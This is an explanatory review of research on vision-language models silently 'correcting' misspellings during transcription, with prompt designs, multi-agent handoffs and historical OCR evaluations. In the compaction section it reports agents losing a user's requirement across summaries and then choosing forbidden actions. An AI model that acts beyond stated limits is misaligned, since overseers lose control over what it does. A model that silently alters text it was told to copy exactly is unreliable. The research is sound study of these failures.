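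Most of the words that the models stopped rewriting once the surroundings were greyed out were copied exactly as printed. The models could therefore read the letters all along, and the surroundings had led them to rewrite the words. Greying out also removes clutter, so the meaning of the surroundings may not explain the whole change. In a further test with 11 models, Cheng and colleagues put identical patches of text into two scenes. The average rewriting rate was 11.15% where the scene matched the expected word and 6.85% where it encouraged literal copying.

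Every model rewrote more when the text was moderately blurred, as we would expect from the odds, and GPT-5.5's rate doubled to 40.20%. Blur also makes models more likely to misread letters, and a misreading is hard to tell from a rewrite when it happens to produce a real word. Swaps between lowercase "l" and "i" had a rewriting rate of 59.78%, perhaps because the letters look so similar.

To roughly measure the prior, Cheng and colleagues used DistilGPT2, a small text-only model, to calculate how much more likely each correct word was than its misspelling. The VLMs rewrote 20.47% of the typos in the fifth of pictures where this gap was smallest, and 38.03% in the fifth where it was largest. The correlation was modest (0.255), and DistilGPT2's probabilities aren't the same as the VLMs', but the result is in the expected direction.

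*PP-OCRv6* (2026), a paper on a small conventional OCR system, shows GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6 and two other VLMs "correcting" deliberate misspellings that the OCR system copied. The developers of this competing system could have chosen examples that flatter it, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

### Inside one vision-language model

Lee and colleagues also examined how Qwen3-VL-4B works internally. The model passes its input through 36 layers, each of which produces a new set of numbers called an internal representation. The researchers highlighted one word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked the model to reply with only that word. They did this with the original and all three altered versions of each page.

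The researchers recorded how much attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) went to the highlighted part of the image at every fourth layer and at the last one. They also compared the model's representation just before the answer with the one for the unaltered page, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

Attention to the altered word generally rose. For scrambled words, it was 2.14 times the normal level at layer 4 and 1.93 times at layer 32, though it dipped slightly in some middle layers. A lack of attention to the altered word therefore doesn't explain the rewriting.

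The representations stayed almost identical through layer 12 and then moved apart. By the last layer, their average similarity was 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for visual substitutions and 0.32 for random letters. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of the scrambled cases and 6.0% of the visual ones, but never when the letters were random. That fits the odds account, since no real word resembles a random string closely enough to replace it.

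The researchers then sorted about 408 scrambled words into four equal groups by how similar their last-layer representations were to those of the correct words. Of the 20 words the model rewrote, 19 were in the most similar group and none were in the two least similar. The model therefore rewrote about 19% of the most similar group. The published figure of 4.66% divides those 19 by all the scrambled words. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model rewrites a word, instead of copying it faithfully, when scrambling has barely moved its representation away from the correct word's.

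The similarity between the two representations may be a sign that a rewrite is coming rather than its cause. The model computes the first token of its answer from the last layer's representation at exactly this point. If it is about to write "problem" for both the clean and the altered page, the two representations should be similar whatever caused the rewriting. Researchers could test this by altering the representation directly and seeing whether the answer changes.

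In about 4% of the altered cases, the answer was a word that resembled neither the original nor the altered form. On a page about disruptive innovation, the highlighted word was originally "Leonardo", and the model answered "innovation" under all three alterations. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the same mechanism, acting on a word too damaged to recover. But 2.8% of the answers for unaltered words were also wrong in this way, so the damage can't explain all of these errors.

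### Measuring how much a word depends on the image

Karamolegkou and colleagues came closer to measuring the prior itself. They took the transcripts that three VLMs had made of printed Greek pages and calculated each token's probability twice, with the page image and with the image removed:

> image gain = log P(token given image and prompt) − log P(token given prompt alone)

The text already written was the same in both calculations. A gain near zero means the model would have been about as likely to write the token without the page. If the prior causes a model to substitute whole words, those substitutions should have a lower gain than small misreadings such as a wrong accent.

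olmOCR-2-7B had a lower median gain for substituted words (0.17) than for small misreadings (1.40). Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite, with 1.97 for substituted words and 1.30 for small misreadings, and Qwen3-VL-2B showed no clear difference. In Arabic, substituted words had the lower median for all three models, but Karamolegkou and colleagues treat that comparison as descriptive only.

So the prior can't be the whole explanation, at least for Greek. A model may write a fluent wrong word because its prior favors that word regardless of the image, or because the shapes on the page resemble it. The transcript looks the same in both cases. Making the model rely more on the image would help with the first cause but might do little for the second.

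### Word length and model size

Two studies found opposite relationships between word length and rewriting. In the probe by Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B rewrote 7.6% to 10.0% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3.2% of those with seven, and none of the 138 longer ones. Cheng and colleagues found that rewriting increased with length in all 15 models, from 14.27% for words of four or five characters to 45.02% for words of ten or more.

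This is probably because the words were altered differently. Scrambling a longer word moves more letters, so the result looks less like the original. The typos on the signs were usually small, such as one doubled or missing letter, so a long word kept nearly all of its letters and still resembled only one real word. If this explanation is right, a VLM is more likely to correct "responsibilty" than "teh", and real typing errors are more like those on the signs than the scrambled words.

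Model size doesn't give a clear answer either. Lee and colleagues compared several sizes of two Qwen families on the English pages. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, and the last column averages the three alterations:

| Model | WER on clean pages | Average points added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.39% | 1.63 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.42% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.25% | 1.28 |
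| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.14% | 1.30 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.17% | 1.19 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.58% | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.29% | 1.93 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.17% | 1.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.21% | 1.38 |

Larger models generally read clean pages better, but above 2B parameters they didn't become steadily more or less sensitive to altered words as size increased. Small differences in this comparison may mean little, because scrambling raised Qwen3-VL-4B's rate by 2.04 points here but by 3.31 in the main results.

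On the signs, larger versions of Qwen3-VL Instruct rewrote more often, with rates of 19.46% at 8B, 27.53% at 32B and 32.39% at 235B. They also made fewer errors of other kinds, so the share they copied exactly stayed between 61% and 62%. The largest model's transcripts are therefore likely to look cleaner, but they may not be more faithful.

All of these figures come from artificial material, so they don't predict how many errors a model will correct in real letters. The FaithC4 pages are computer-rendered, without the stains, handwriting or scanning faults of real documents, and they contain misspellings few people would make, such as "sdanartd" for "standard". The signs are generated pictures that Cheng and colleagues designed to provoke rewriting.

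Lee and colleagues did run one test on real documents, asking systems to find ten-character product codes in 150 files. Systems that ran OCR first and gave the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored a median of 93.5%, compared with 68.6% for VLMs that worked directly from the page images. The codes resemble FaithC4's random strings, and systems that did badly on those strings tended to do badly on the codes too. But the OCR systems also used a stronger model to pick out the codes, so reading accuracy may not explain the whole gap.

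### Repair in models that only read text

Language models also compensate for typos when no image is involved. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave text-only models definitions such as "a young swan" and had them supply the word ("cygnet"). They used only definitions that each model answered correctly, then inserted stray characters, as in "a youneg s5wan". With one typo, the 2B version of Google's Gemma 2 still got 86% right, and the 27B version got 95%.

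The researchers then looked for neurons, the small units inside a model's layers, that were more active when the text had typos. A typo also changes how a word splits into tokens ("young" is one token, while "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg"), and they accounted for this. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most to typos cut the 2B model's accuracy from 86% to 73% on misspelled definitions and from 100% to 84% on clean ones. Switching off the same number of random neurons made little difference to either.

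The units that respond to typos also seem to process ordinary language, so engineers probably can't just remove a "spelling corrector" from a model. However, Tsuji and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish neurons that help repair a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts.

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) adds causal evidence about a related process. The researchers found that models given words split into single characters rebuilt the whole words internally, and they intervened on those rebuilt words to test whether the models relied on them. The experiment shows how a model can get from letters to a familiar word. It doesn't show what happens to a misspelling, because it changed how the text was divided and left the spelling alone.

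This kind of repair helps a model answer a question that contains a typo, because the answer depends on what the writer meant. But a copy must also preserve the letters the writer used. None of these text-only experiments tested copying, so they make the explanation for rewriting more plausible but don't prove it.

### Why the same models are poor proofreaders

Models may correct spelling without being asked, but *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* found that they didn't do it well on request. Its benchmark, ReViCo, consists of real Chinese and English images, many with natural spelling errors that volunteers found online. The prompt asked the model to check every word and list each misspelling with its correction.

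GPT-4o was the best model on individual corrections. Of the corrections it made, 59.0% were right (precision), and it corrected 30.0% of the actual errors (recall). Its F1, which combines the two, was 38.8 out of 100. In a smaller comparison with 50 faulty images, people corrected every error in 41 images and GPT-4o did so in 16.

Later models haven't clearly improved on this. *ReViCo* (2026), a paper on the benchmark, reports an F1 of 38.2 for GPT-5.4 on individual corrections, almost the same as GPT-4o's. GPT-5.4 was better at detecting whether an image contained an error, with an F1 of 75.6 against GPT-4o's 64.7.

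Both findings can be true because rewriting and proofreading are different tasks. A model can rewrite "prbolem" just by producing the more likely word. To report the error, it has to keep the printed form, recognize that it is wrong and give both versions. It can't do this if it has already corrected the word while reading the image.

Silent correction can't account for every missed error. Most models did better when they wrote out the text first, so their copies probably kept many of the errors. Comparing exact transcripts of the ReViCo images with the models' lists of errors would show how often a model missed an error because it had silently corrected it.

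Some of the errors in ReViCo are real words in the wrong place, such as "quite" for "quiet", or "tongues" on a bakery sign that should say "tongs". A language prior favours likely words. Because both words in each pair are common, the prior is less likely to make a model change the wrong one, so the model may copy it faithfully. It then fails as a proofreader, because finding the error requires it to work out what the sign is for.

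### Whether training for helpfulness adds to the problem

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and be helpful. That training might encourage rewriting, for instance if the people who judge the model's answers prefer tidy text. This is plausible, but no published experiment appears to have tested it on copying tasks.

The closest studies did not measure copying. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compared models before and after instruction training. The trained versions did better overall, but typos often reduced their scores at least as much. The study scored answers to tasks, and a model can answer a misspelled question correctly whether or not it would keep the misspelling in a copy.

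*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) tested copying with paragraphs of meaningless "lorem ipsum" text. Models with and without instruction training made errors in the same places, where a repeated passage left more than one possible continuation. These errors can therefore occur without instruction training. The text had no misspellings to correct, so the result doesn't show why models correct errors they are asked to copy.

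Other kinds of further training seem to affect rewriting too. Qwen3-VL has an Instruct version and a Thinking version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Cheng and colleagues found that at 8B, the Thinking version rewrote 37.90% of the typos and the Instruct version rewrote 19.46%. At 32B, the rates were 44.43% and 27.53%, and at 235B there was no real difference. In one case, the 8B Thinking model repeated the printed "uher" in its reasoning, questioned it and answered "usher", while the Instruct model copied it. Such explicit questioning was rare. Only seven of the reasoning texts that led to a rewrite contained both spellings.

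Training can also push a model towards exact copying. Cheng and colleagues trained a 4B Qwen3-VL model on 300 pairs of clear and blurred images, with the printed text as the right answer. The share of test images it copied exactly rose from 67.93% to 81.90%, and a further round of training that rewarded exact matches raised it to 82.44%. This was a pilot that tested one model on the same kind of generated images it was trained on. General training for transcription doesn't guarantee exact copying. In FaithC4, rewrites made up a larger share of errors for olmOCR-2, a specialist transcription model, than for any other model tested.

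Researchers could test whether helpfulness training causes the rewriting by comparing versions of a model from before and after that training. They could show both versions several examples of exact copying, so that the earlier one could do the task without understanding instructions, then give both the same misspelled text and count the errors each one kept. If both rewrote equally often, the cause would be something the model learned before helpfulness training.

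## Wording the instruction

The obvious way to prevent unwanted corrections is to tell the model not to make them. Lee and colleagues tried this with two small models on FaithC4's English pages. They extended their usual prompt to warn that the document might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters. The longer prompt also told the model to transcribe everything exactly as it appeared, without fixing any words. In a third condition, they used the longer prompt with reasoning switched on.

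| Model and prompt | WER on clean pages | Points added by scrambling | Points added by similar letters | Points added by random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, usual prompt | 0.29% | 2.04 | 2.05 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, longer prompt | 0.66% | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, longer prompt and reasoning | 0.29% | 1.21 | 1.52 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, usual prompt | 0.25% | 1.48 | 1.63 | 0.74 |
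| Qwen3.5-4B, longer prompt | 0.34% | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, longer prompt and reasoning | 0.44% | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.41 |

The baselines here differ from those in the main experiment, so these figures are comparable only with each other. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the instruction removed almost half the damage from scrambling:

> (2.04 − 1.07) / 2.04 = 48%

The other five reductions were between 30% and 35%. Total WER fell by less, because errors on clean pages rose. If each increase is added to the clean-page rate in the same row, Qwen3-VL-4B's total WER on scrambled pages fell by 26%, from 2.33% to 1.73%. On pages with random letters, it fell by only 10%.

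Lee and colleagues think the models became more conservative once they expected errors, which would explain the rise on clean pages. But Qwen3-VL-4B's clean-page rate returned to 0.29% with reasoning switched on, even though the model wrote no reasoning. Either the setting changed something else or the rate varies between runs, so the instruction may not have caused the rise.

Switching on reasoning did little for these two models, but Qwen3.5-4B produced only empty reasoning blocks, so the test doesn't show whether actual reasoning would help. The Thinking models that Cheng and colleagues tested did reason, and they mostly rewrote more typos.

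The longer prompt both warned of errors and prohibited corrections. The results don't show which part helped, so an instruction should include both. The scores also don't show how many rewritten words the instruction prevented. *When Low CER is Not Enough* found that rewriting can persist on real documents even under an explicit instruction.

### Describing the period and its letters

An instruction can also describe the text. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (Levchenko, 2025) compared three prompts on Russian books from the second half of the 18th century. These books use letters that Russian has since dropped, such as ѣ, but not some older letters, such as ѡ, that had already gone out of use in this kind of print.

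| Prompt | What it says about the book | Letters to keep | Letters that should be absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple English | 18th-century and Russian | No list, only a request to preserve the old spelling | Not mentioned |
| Detailed English | Year, title and publication details | Listed | Not mentioned |
| Detailed Russian | The same, plus the spelling reforms before and after the period | Listed and named | Listed |

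The detailed Russian prompt significantly reduced errors for several models, including Claude 3.7, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest average reductions were about 2 percentage points in CER and 3 in WER. Claude 3.7's CER on full pages was 7.32% in the main results, so a 2-point reduction would remove roughly a quarter of its errors. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini changed less. The detailed English prompt made some results worse, but Levchenko doesn't say in the text which models did worse or by how much.

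More detail is therefore not always better. It's also unclear why the Russian prompt worked, because it differed from the English one in both language and content. Testing an English translation of the Russian prompt would separate these two effects. If the translation still brought the gain, the extra information about the reforms and the absent letters would be what helped.

Levchenko suspects that models treat rare old letters as a general sign of old text and so insert letters from the wrong period. The experiment can't show whether calling a page "historical" makes this worse, because all three prompts named the 18th century and there was no prompt without the label to compare them with. Levchenko reports the prompts' effect only on CER and WER, so it is unknown whether the list of absent letters kept those letters out of the transcripts.

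For some models, the amount of text in the image mattered more than the wording. GPT-4o's character error rate rose from 9.23% on full pages to 23.75% on single lines, while Claude 3.7's fell from 7.32% to 5.63%. Anyone comparing two prompts should test both with the same amount of text per image.

### A prompt from a manuscript study

*Impact of Iterative Fine-Tuning on Transcription Accuracy in Complex Historical Sanskrit Manuscripts* (Chincholikar, Gopalan and Hasabnis, 2026) includes the prompt given to Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert in Indian texts and old handwriting, and asks for a "diplomatic transcription (OCR)" of the page in Devanagari script. The model must transcribe line by line, outline each line with coordinates, and return only JSON, a structured format that programs can read.

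Most of the prompt is about coordinates and format. The only instruction to keep the scribe's errors is the word "diplomatic", which has more than one meaning. The prompt doesn't mention slips, abbreviations or unreadable characters. Its JSON template has a field for the text of each line but none for doubts, and the only status it shows is "success".

The researchers had more detailed rules for their own reference transcripts. They left out characters that the scribe had scratched out beyond recognition and signs that link the main text to its commentary. The prompt included neither rule, so a model that carefully copied a linking sign would be marked wrong against the reference. Anyone who plans to score a copy should give the copyist the scoring rules first.

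Better wording probably wouldn't have fixed these transcripts. On the easiest manuscript, the character error rate ranged from 35% for Gemini to 74% for GPT-5.6 Terra, partly because the models had trouble with the layout. The researchers tried only one prompt, so they can't say how much it helped. When a third of the characters are wrong, a reader can't tell a scribe's slip from the model's misreading, however the instruction is worded.

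### An instruction to adapt

This instruction would suit the invented letter from the 1790s:

> 1. This copy is for an archive whose readers study the writer's spelling, so a corrected word is an error in the copy.
> 2. Copy every word as written, with its spelling, capitals, punctuation and abbreviations. Do not correct, modernize or expand anything. Type a long s as an ordinary s. Ignore line breaks.
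> 3. The letter contains misspellings such as "recieved" and old spellings such as "publick". The writer may spell a word in several ways. Do not make the spellings consistent, and do not add old forms that are not on the page.
> 4. Write [illegible] where you cannot read a word. Put [?] after a word you are unsure of.
> 5. Return two fields. Put only the copy in "text". List suspected errors in the source under "notes".

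None of these experiments compared prompts with and without a stated purpose, so only practice supports the opening line, which says why the archive wants the copy. The line is still worth including because no list of rules covers everything on a page. A model that knows the purpose has some basis for deciding what to do with, say, a word the writer crossed out.

**Level of transcription.** Telling the agent not to correct anything has the best evidence, from the test by Lee and colleagues. The rest of that line follows editorial practice by specifying how to treat each feature separately, and it avoids the ambiguous word "diplomatic".

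**Named forms.** The longer FaithC4 prompt named the kinds of error to expect, and Levchenko's Russian prompt named letters to keep and letters to avoid, but neither experiment isolated the effect of naming them. A model that has just read "publick" in its instructions may also write it where the original has "public". This risk is speculative, but it is a good reason to take examples from the document itself and to tell the model not to add old forms. If nobody has looked at the pages yet, the instruction can leave out examples and say that the pages may contain misspellings.

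Archives have long asked volunteers to mark text they can't read. The two prompt comparisons don't test whether models follow such an instruction, because the FaithC4 pages were fully legible and Levchenko's prompts included no mark for unreadable text. If the source itself contains square brackets, the instruction should specify a different mark.

**Suspected errors.** A separate field for these is also a matter of practice. Levchenko's prompts and the Sanskrit prompt all require structured output without explanations, which suits a program but gives the model nowhere to report an odd spelling. With a second field, the output for the invented line could look like this:

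```json
{
  "text": "Wm. recieved the publick money on the 5th inst.",
  "notes": ["recieved: probably an error for received"]
}
```

"Text" should come before "notes". A language model writes its output in order, so it will finish the copy before writing any corrections. That may make it less likely to use a correction in the copy, though this too needs testing.

Models respond differently to the same wording, so it makes sense to test an instruction before using it on a whole collection. Levchenko suggests a pilot of 10 to 20 pages for adapting her evaluation method to other historical prints. A pilot of that size could also be used to compare two instructions, if someone has transcribed the pages exactly by hand. It would show a large difference between the instructions but could easily miss one as small as those in FaithC4.

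### When the instruction doesn't reach the next agent

Even a well-worded instruction to preserve errors works only for the agents that receive it. Suppose one agent copies the letter exactly and passes the text to a second agent, which formats it for a website. The second agent has been told to produce a clean page, so it corrects "recieved", and the published copy is wrong even though both agents followed their instructions. A summarizing agent can make the same mistake in the sentences it quotes, and a proofreading agent almost certainly will, because its job is to correct errors.

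A single agent can also lose the instruction during a long job. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software may replace the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions that included compaction. The researchers used one language model to find 269 requirements users had stated, and another to judge whether the next summary kept them.

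The summaries dropped 19% of the requirements overall, but 35.9% of those about how the agent should work (14 of 39) and 36.8% of those about what it should leave alone. "Keep the spelling as it stands" resembles both kinds. The exact rates may not carry over to transcription, since they come from coding sessions and a second judge put the overall loss at 24.5%. But even a moderate loss rate compounds over repeated summaries. If each summary independently had a 35.9% chance of dropping the rule, the rule would survive three summaries only about 26% of the time (0.641³).

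A requirement can also remain in the summary but no longer read as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this with invented office tasks. One model call correctly found that an action lacked a required approval, another wrote a handoff, and a third chose what to do without seeing the full policy. The requirement always survived when the handoff carried it forward directly. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the handoffs had omitted it, left out essential parts or reduced it to a caveat. The third call chose the forbidden action in 31.9% of those cases.

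In a separate test, Sun and colleagues repaired damaged handoffs by adding back four pieces of information. The share of cases in which the final agent recognized the requirement rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The same four pieces translate readily to a transcript:

| Piece of information | In the office tasks | For an exact transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Stop label | Do not send | Do not change the wording or spelling |
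| Unmet condition | Approval is missing | Nobody has checked the proposed change against the source |
| Who can lift it | The security reviewer | The archive's editor |
| What to do meanwhile | Request approval | List suspected errors in the notes |

The stop label accounted for most of the effect. In another comparison, adding it alone reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing condition left them at 73.4%. For a transcript, this suggests that a note saying "the letter contains old spellings" is weak, because the next agent may treat the spellings as a problem to fix. "Do not change the spelling" makes that less likely. However, none of these tasks involved copying, and a ban on sending a file may be easier to follow than a ban on correcting words, which a model can break without any sign that it has detected the change.

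By default, models shouldn't follow instructions they find in files, so an agent that reads "do not change the spelling" at the top of a transcript may give it little weight. Whoever sets up the workflow should therefore put the rule in each agent's own instructions, where it has authority, and also keep it with the transcript so that people and later agents know why the errors are there.

The person or software assigning each step should also pass on the rule's original wording, not the previous agent's account of it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested chains of eight agents on small text games with hidden rules. Each agent left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. The chains learned less than a single agent that kept its whole history. In the games where this loss was greatest, agents recovered 70% to 82% of it when they could write their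 notes from the full record of earlier games, rather than just the last note and their own game. Telling them to record evidence or keep a structured list changed little.

Liu's agents had to discover the rules they passed on, which is harder than repeating a written rule. A copying instruction exists in full from the start, so a program can paste it into every step. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes a system that does part of this by including the original task in every request for a summary. The summarizing model sees the instruction but can still leave it out of the summary. A program can keep the instruction even then by pasting it in after the summary.

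Where developers can't add such a step, they can change the request for the summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested a version of Anthropic's summarization prompt with an added line to preserve all the user's side constraints (conditions attached to the main task). A template in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) puts rules under a separate heading from findings and next steps. This also guards against a summary presenting as a rule something the user never asked for. For instance, if an agent notes that it typed the long s as an ordinary s, the next agent could take the note as permission to modernize spelling.

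Giving every agent the rule doesn't fully protect the text if each agent has to write it out again. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), frontier models damaged an average of 25% of a document's content over long chains of edits. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that tighter prompts reduced the distortion in repeated translation but couldn't prevent it. Both studies involved heavier changes than formatting a letter, but the safest arrangement is still to save the exact transcript as a file that later agents can read but not alter. A summarizing agent can then quote from that file, a formatting agent can work on a copy, and a proofreading agent can list suspected errors without changing the text.

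## Historical documents and OCR digitization

An archive digitizing old documents has to produce an exact transcript from page images before it can protect that transcript from later changes. The staff choose a system, decide how much of each page it processes at once, run it, decide whether a second model should correct the result, and record what changed. Errors carry over from each stage to the next. If the first model writes "received" where the page has "recieved", a corrector that works only from the text has no evidence of the original spelling.

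### Choosing a system

The main choice is between a vision-language model and a system built only to recognize text. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose vision-language model, with TrOCR, a smaller model made for OCR, on English books from the early 18th century onward. The researchers trained both models further on about 195,000 images of single printed lines, using transcripts that kept old spellings and the long s. They tested both on about 10,000 lines from other books.

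| | Qwen | TrOCR |
|---|---|---|
| CER | 0.60% | 1.05% |
| WER | 2.48% | 3.89% |
| Changes to old forms | "Antient" to "Ancient", "imploy" to "employ", "Cæsar" to "Caesar" | Mostly joined letters, as in "Cæsar" to "Caesar" |
| Other errors | "rigorously enforced" to "merely enforced" | "see Lords" to "see hards" |

Qwen made fewer errors than TrOCR, but a reader is much more likely to notice TrOCR's "hards" than Qwen's "merely". Many of the errors from both models were real words, though, and TrOCR also turned "inequality" into "incapable". Vesalainen and colleagues don't count modernized spellings separately, but their examples show that Qwen still modernized some spellings after training on literal transcripts.

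To compare the systems fairly, an archive would need to know how many errors would remain after someone had proofread the transcript without the page image:

> hidden errors = all errors × share that a proofreader would miss

TrOCR made 1.76 times as many character errors as Qwen (1.05/0.60, before rounding). Qwen would therefore leave more hard-to-see errors than TrOCR only if the share of its errors that are hard to see were more than 1.76 times TrOCR's. Nobody has measured those shares. Vesalainen and colleagues think Qwen's lower error rate may outweigh its disadvantages even for demanding editions, provided that editors watch for normalization. That is reasonable if editors will compare the text with the page, but less so if nobody will.

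*When Low CER is Not Enough* found a bigger gap between systems on poor scans. Its 175 test pages come from the Berrutti archive, a microfilm collection of more than three million pages, mostly from Uruguayan government agencies under the dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Human rights investigators use such records to identify victims, so a wrong name can do harm. The researchers compared 17 systems and told those that accepted a free-form prompt to preserve the original spelling, accents and abbreviations, not to invent missing text, and to write "[ilegible]" only for unreadable text.

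The best VLM by median CER was Qwen 3.6 with reasoning switched on, at 1.72%. docTR, the best traditional program, had 5.74%. The gap in median WER was even wider, at 5.01% against 25.15%. The means tell a different story: 11.17% CER for Qwen and 10.23% for docTR. If half of Qwen's pages had a CER of 1.72% or less, the other half must have averaged at least

> 2 × 11.17% − 1.72% = 20.6%

Some VLMs skipped large parts of a page, and others repeated text endlessly, often at a long row of dots. An archive that looked only at the median would miss these failures.

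Qwen corrected the spelling in these documents unevenly, repairing "avejas" but keeping "permamentes", even though the prompt asked for the original spelling. The prompt didn't warn that the pages contained misspellings, and one that did might have prevented some of the corrections. *When Low CER is Not Enough* gives examples of the problem but doesn't count how many of the source's misspellings each system lost.

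An archive with a large, uniform collection can also train a recognition system on its own pages. Levchenko trained TrOCR on about 500 corrected pages of her 18th-century Russian books and got a character error rate (CER) of 1.83% on held-out material. Off-the-shelf systems did far worse on a 100-page sample. Tesseract had a CER of 21.55%, and a model from Transkribus, a transcription platform for historians, had 26.93%. The Transkribus model's developers had trained it on similar Russian print and reported a CER of 2.40% on their own data, so a developer's published error rate is a poor guide to how a system will do on someone else's pages.

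The best general model in her study, Gemini-2.5-Pro, had a CER of 3.36% without any special training. Its WER was lower than the trained TrOCR's, at 4.69% against 7.82%. One wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error, so scattered errors raise the WER much more than the CER, while a missing line raises both by similar amounts. TrOCR therefore probably made more scattered errors, and Gemini probably lost or misplaced more whole passages. The comparison is rough because TrOCR was given pre-cut lines and the two models were scored on different sets of pages.

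Correcting 500 pages by hand makes sense for a collection of 50,000 pages, but not for a box of 40 letters. For the letters, an archive can transcribe a few pages exactly, run two or three systems on them, and check which words each one gets wrong. If the transcripts are for searching, the system with the fewest errors is usually the better choice. If linguists will study the spelling, a system that leaves "hards" in the text may be more useful than one that writes "Ancient" for "Antient".

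### How much of the page to show

A model can receive a whole page, a single line, or something in between. Levchenko compared full pages with single lines and with a moving window of three lines, from which the model transcribed the middle one. These are the character error rates for five of the 11 models in her results:

| Model | Full page | Single line | Three-line window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3.36% | 9.35% | 7.83% |
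| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.94% | 18.79% | 25.63% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 5.81% | 7.70% | 8.87% |
| Claude-3.5 | 6.79% | 5.73% | 7.17% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 15.94% | 8.98% | 14.95% |

Seven of the 11 models did best with the full page, and none did best with the window. A full page gives the model more context for reading an unclear letter, but also more chances to lose its place. The number of lines on a page was one of the strongest predictors of error, with a correlation of up to 0.55 for the weaker models, though the best models handled long pages well.

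Context may also make models more likely to rewrite text. Cheng and colleagues found that models corrected fewer typos on signs when the surrounding scene was greyed out. Similarly, giving a model a full page could reduce total errors but increase silent corrections. Levchenko's results can't show whether this happens, because she reports errors on old letters only for full pages.

Line-by-line transcription has its own problems, because software must first find and cut out the lines, and very short lines give the model little context. In the English test, Qwen's WER was 9.19% on short lines and 2.29% on long ones, and TrOCR's was 15.28% and 3.61%. Headings, page numbers and the last lines of paragraphs are often short, so they are worth extra attention. But line-by-line input also stops a model from joining a word that the printer split across two lines, which is partly why Vesalainen and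 colleagues chose it.

Scans of bound books often include a strip of the facing page, which conventional OCR programs may transcribe. The archive can crop the images or, if it uses a VLM, tell the model to ignore the strip.

A sensible procedure is to transcribe full pages first, then redo any that fail in smaller pieces. Failures include transcripts that have far fewer lines than the image or repeat the same phrase twenty times.

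### Counting old letters separately

An overall error rate doesn't show whether a system keeps the features that make a document historically useful. Levchenko therefore added two measures for her 1,029 pages from 428 books printed between about 1750 and 1800. The measures relate to two Russian spelling reforms. Between 1708 and 1710, Peter the Great introduced a simpler typeface for Russian, the Civil font, and dropped several letters of the older Church Slavonic script. A 1918 reform removed more letters, including ѣ and і, along with the silent ъ at the ends of words.

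| Letter | In these books | In today's Russian |
|---|---|---|
| ѣ | Normal | е |
| ъ at the end of a word | Normal | Omitted |
| і | Normal | и |
| ї | Normal, but giving way to і by the end of the century | и |
| ѧ | Already obsolete | я |
| ѡ | Already obsolete | о |

Her Historical Character Preservation Rate covers the letters that belong to the period:

> preservation rate = period letters copied correctly / period letters in the reference transcript

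Her Archaic Insertion Rate covers letters such as ѧ and ѡ, which the printers no longer used. She reports it as either the share of files that contain any such letter or the average number per document. An archive needs to measure both preservation and insertion, because a model that modernizes everything would score perfectly on insertion but badly on preservation, while a model that adds medieval letters could score well on preservation despite those errors.

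Levchenko's main results state preservation the other way round, as an error rate on period letters. A second paper on almost the same pages, Levchenko's *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, adds the insertions per document:

| Model | CER | Error on period letters | Obsolete letters inserted per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3.36% | 9.83% | 0.02 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.94% | 12.86% | 1.06 |
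| Qwen-2.5-VL | 5.81% | 16.40% | 0.03 |
| Claude-3.5 | 6.79% | 15.24% | 0.02 |
| o4-mini | 6.87% | 18.38% | 0.40 |
| Claude-3.7 | 7.32% | 15.29% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.90% | 16.94% | 0.32 |

Even Gemini-2.5-Pro got period letters wrong almost three times as often as characters in general. Gemini-2.0 had a lower character error rate (CER) than Claude-3.5 (6.14% against 6.79%) but more than twice the error rate on period letters (32.00% against 15.24%). An archive that chose between these two by CER alone would pick the worse one for studying spelling.

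The models did much worse on ї than their average for all period letters, preserving it in only 2.1% to 30.3% of cases and usually replacing it with і. By contrast, Gemini-2.5-Pro kept 93.1% of the ъ and 91.7% of the ѣ. Because ъ ended so many words, it counts for far more in the average than ї. Anyone who adapts the measure to another collection should report each letter separately.

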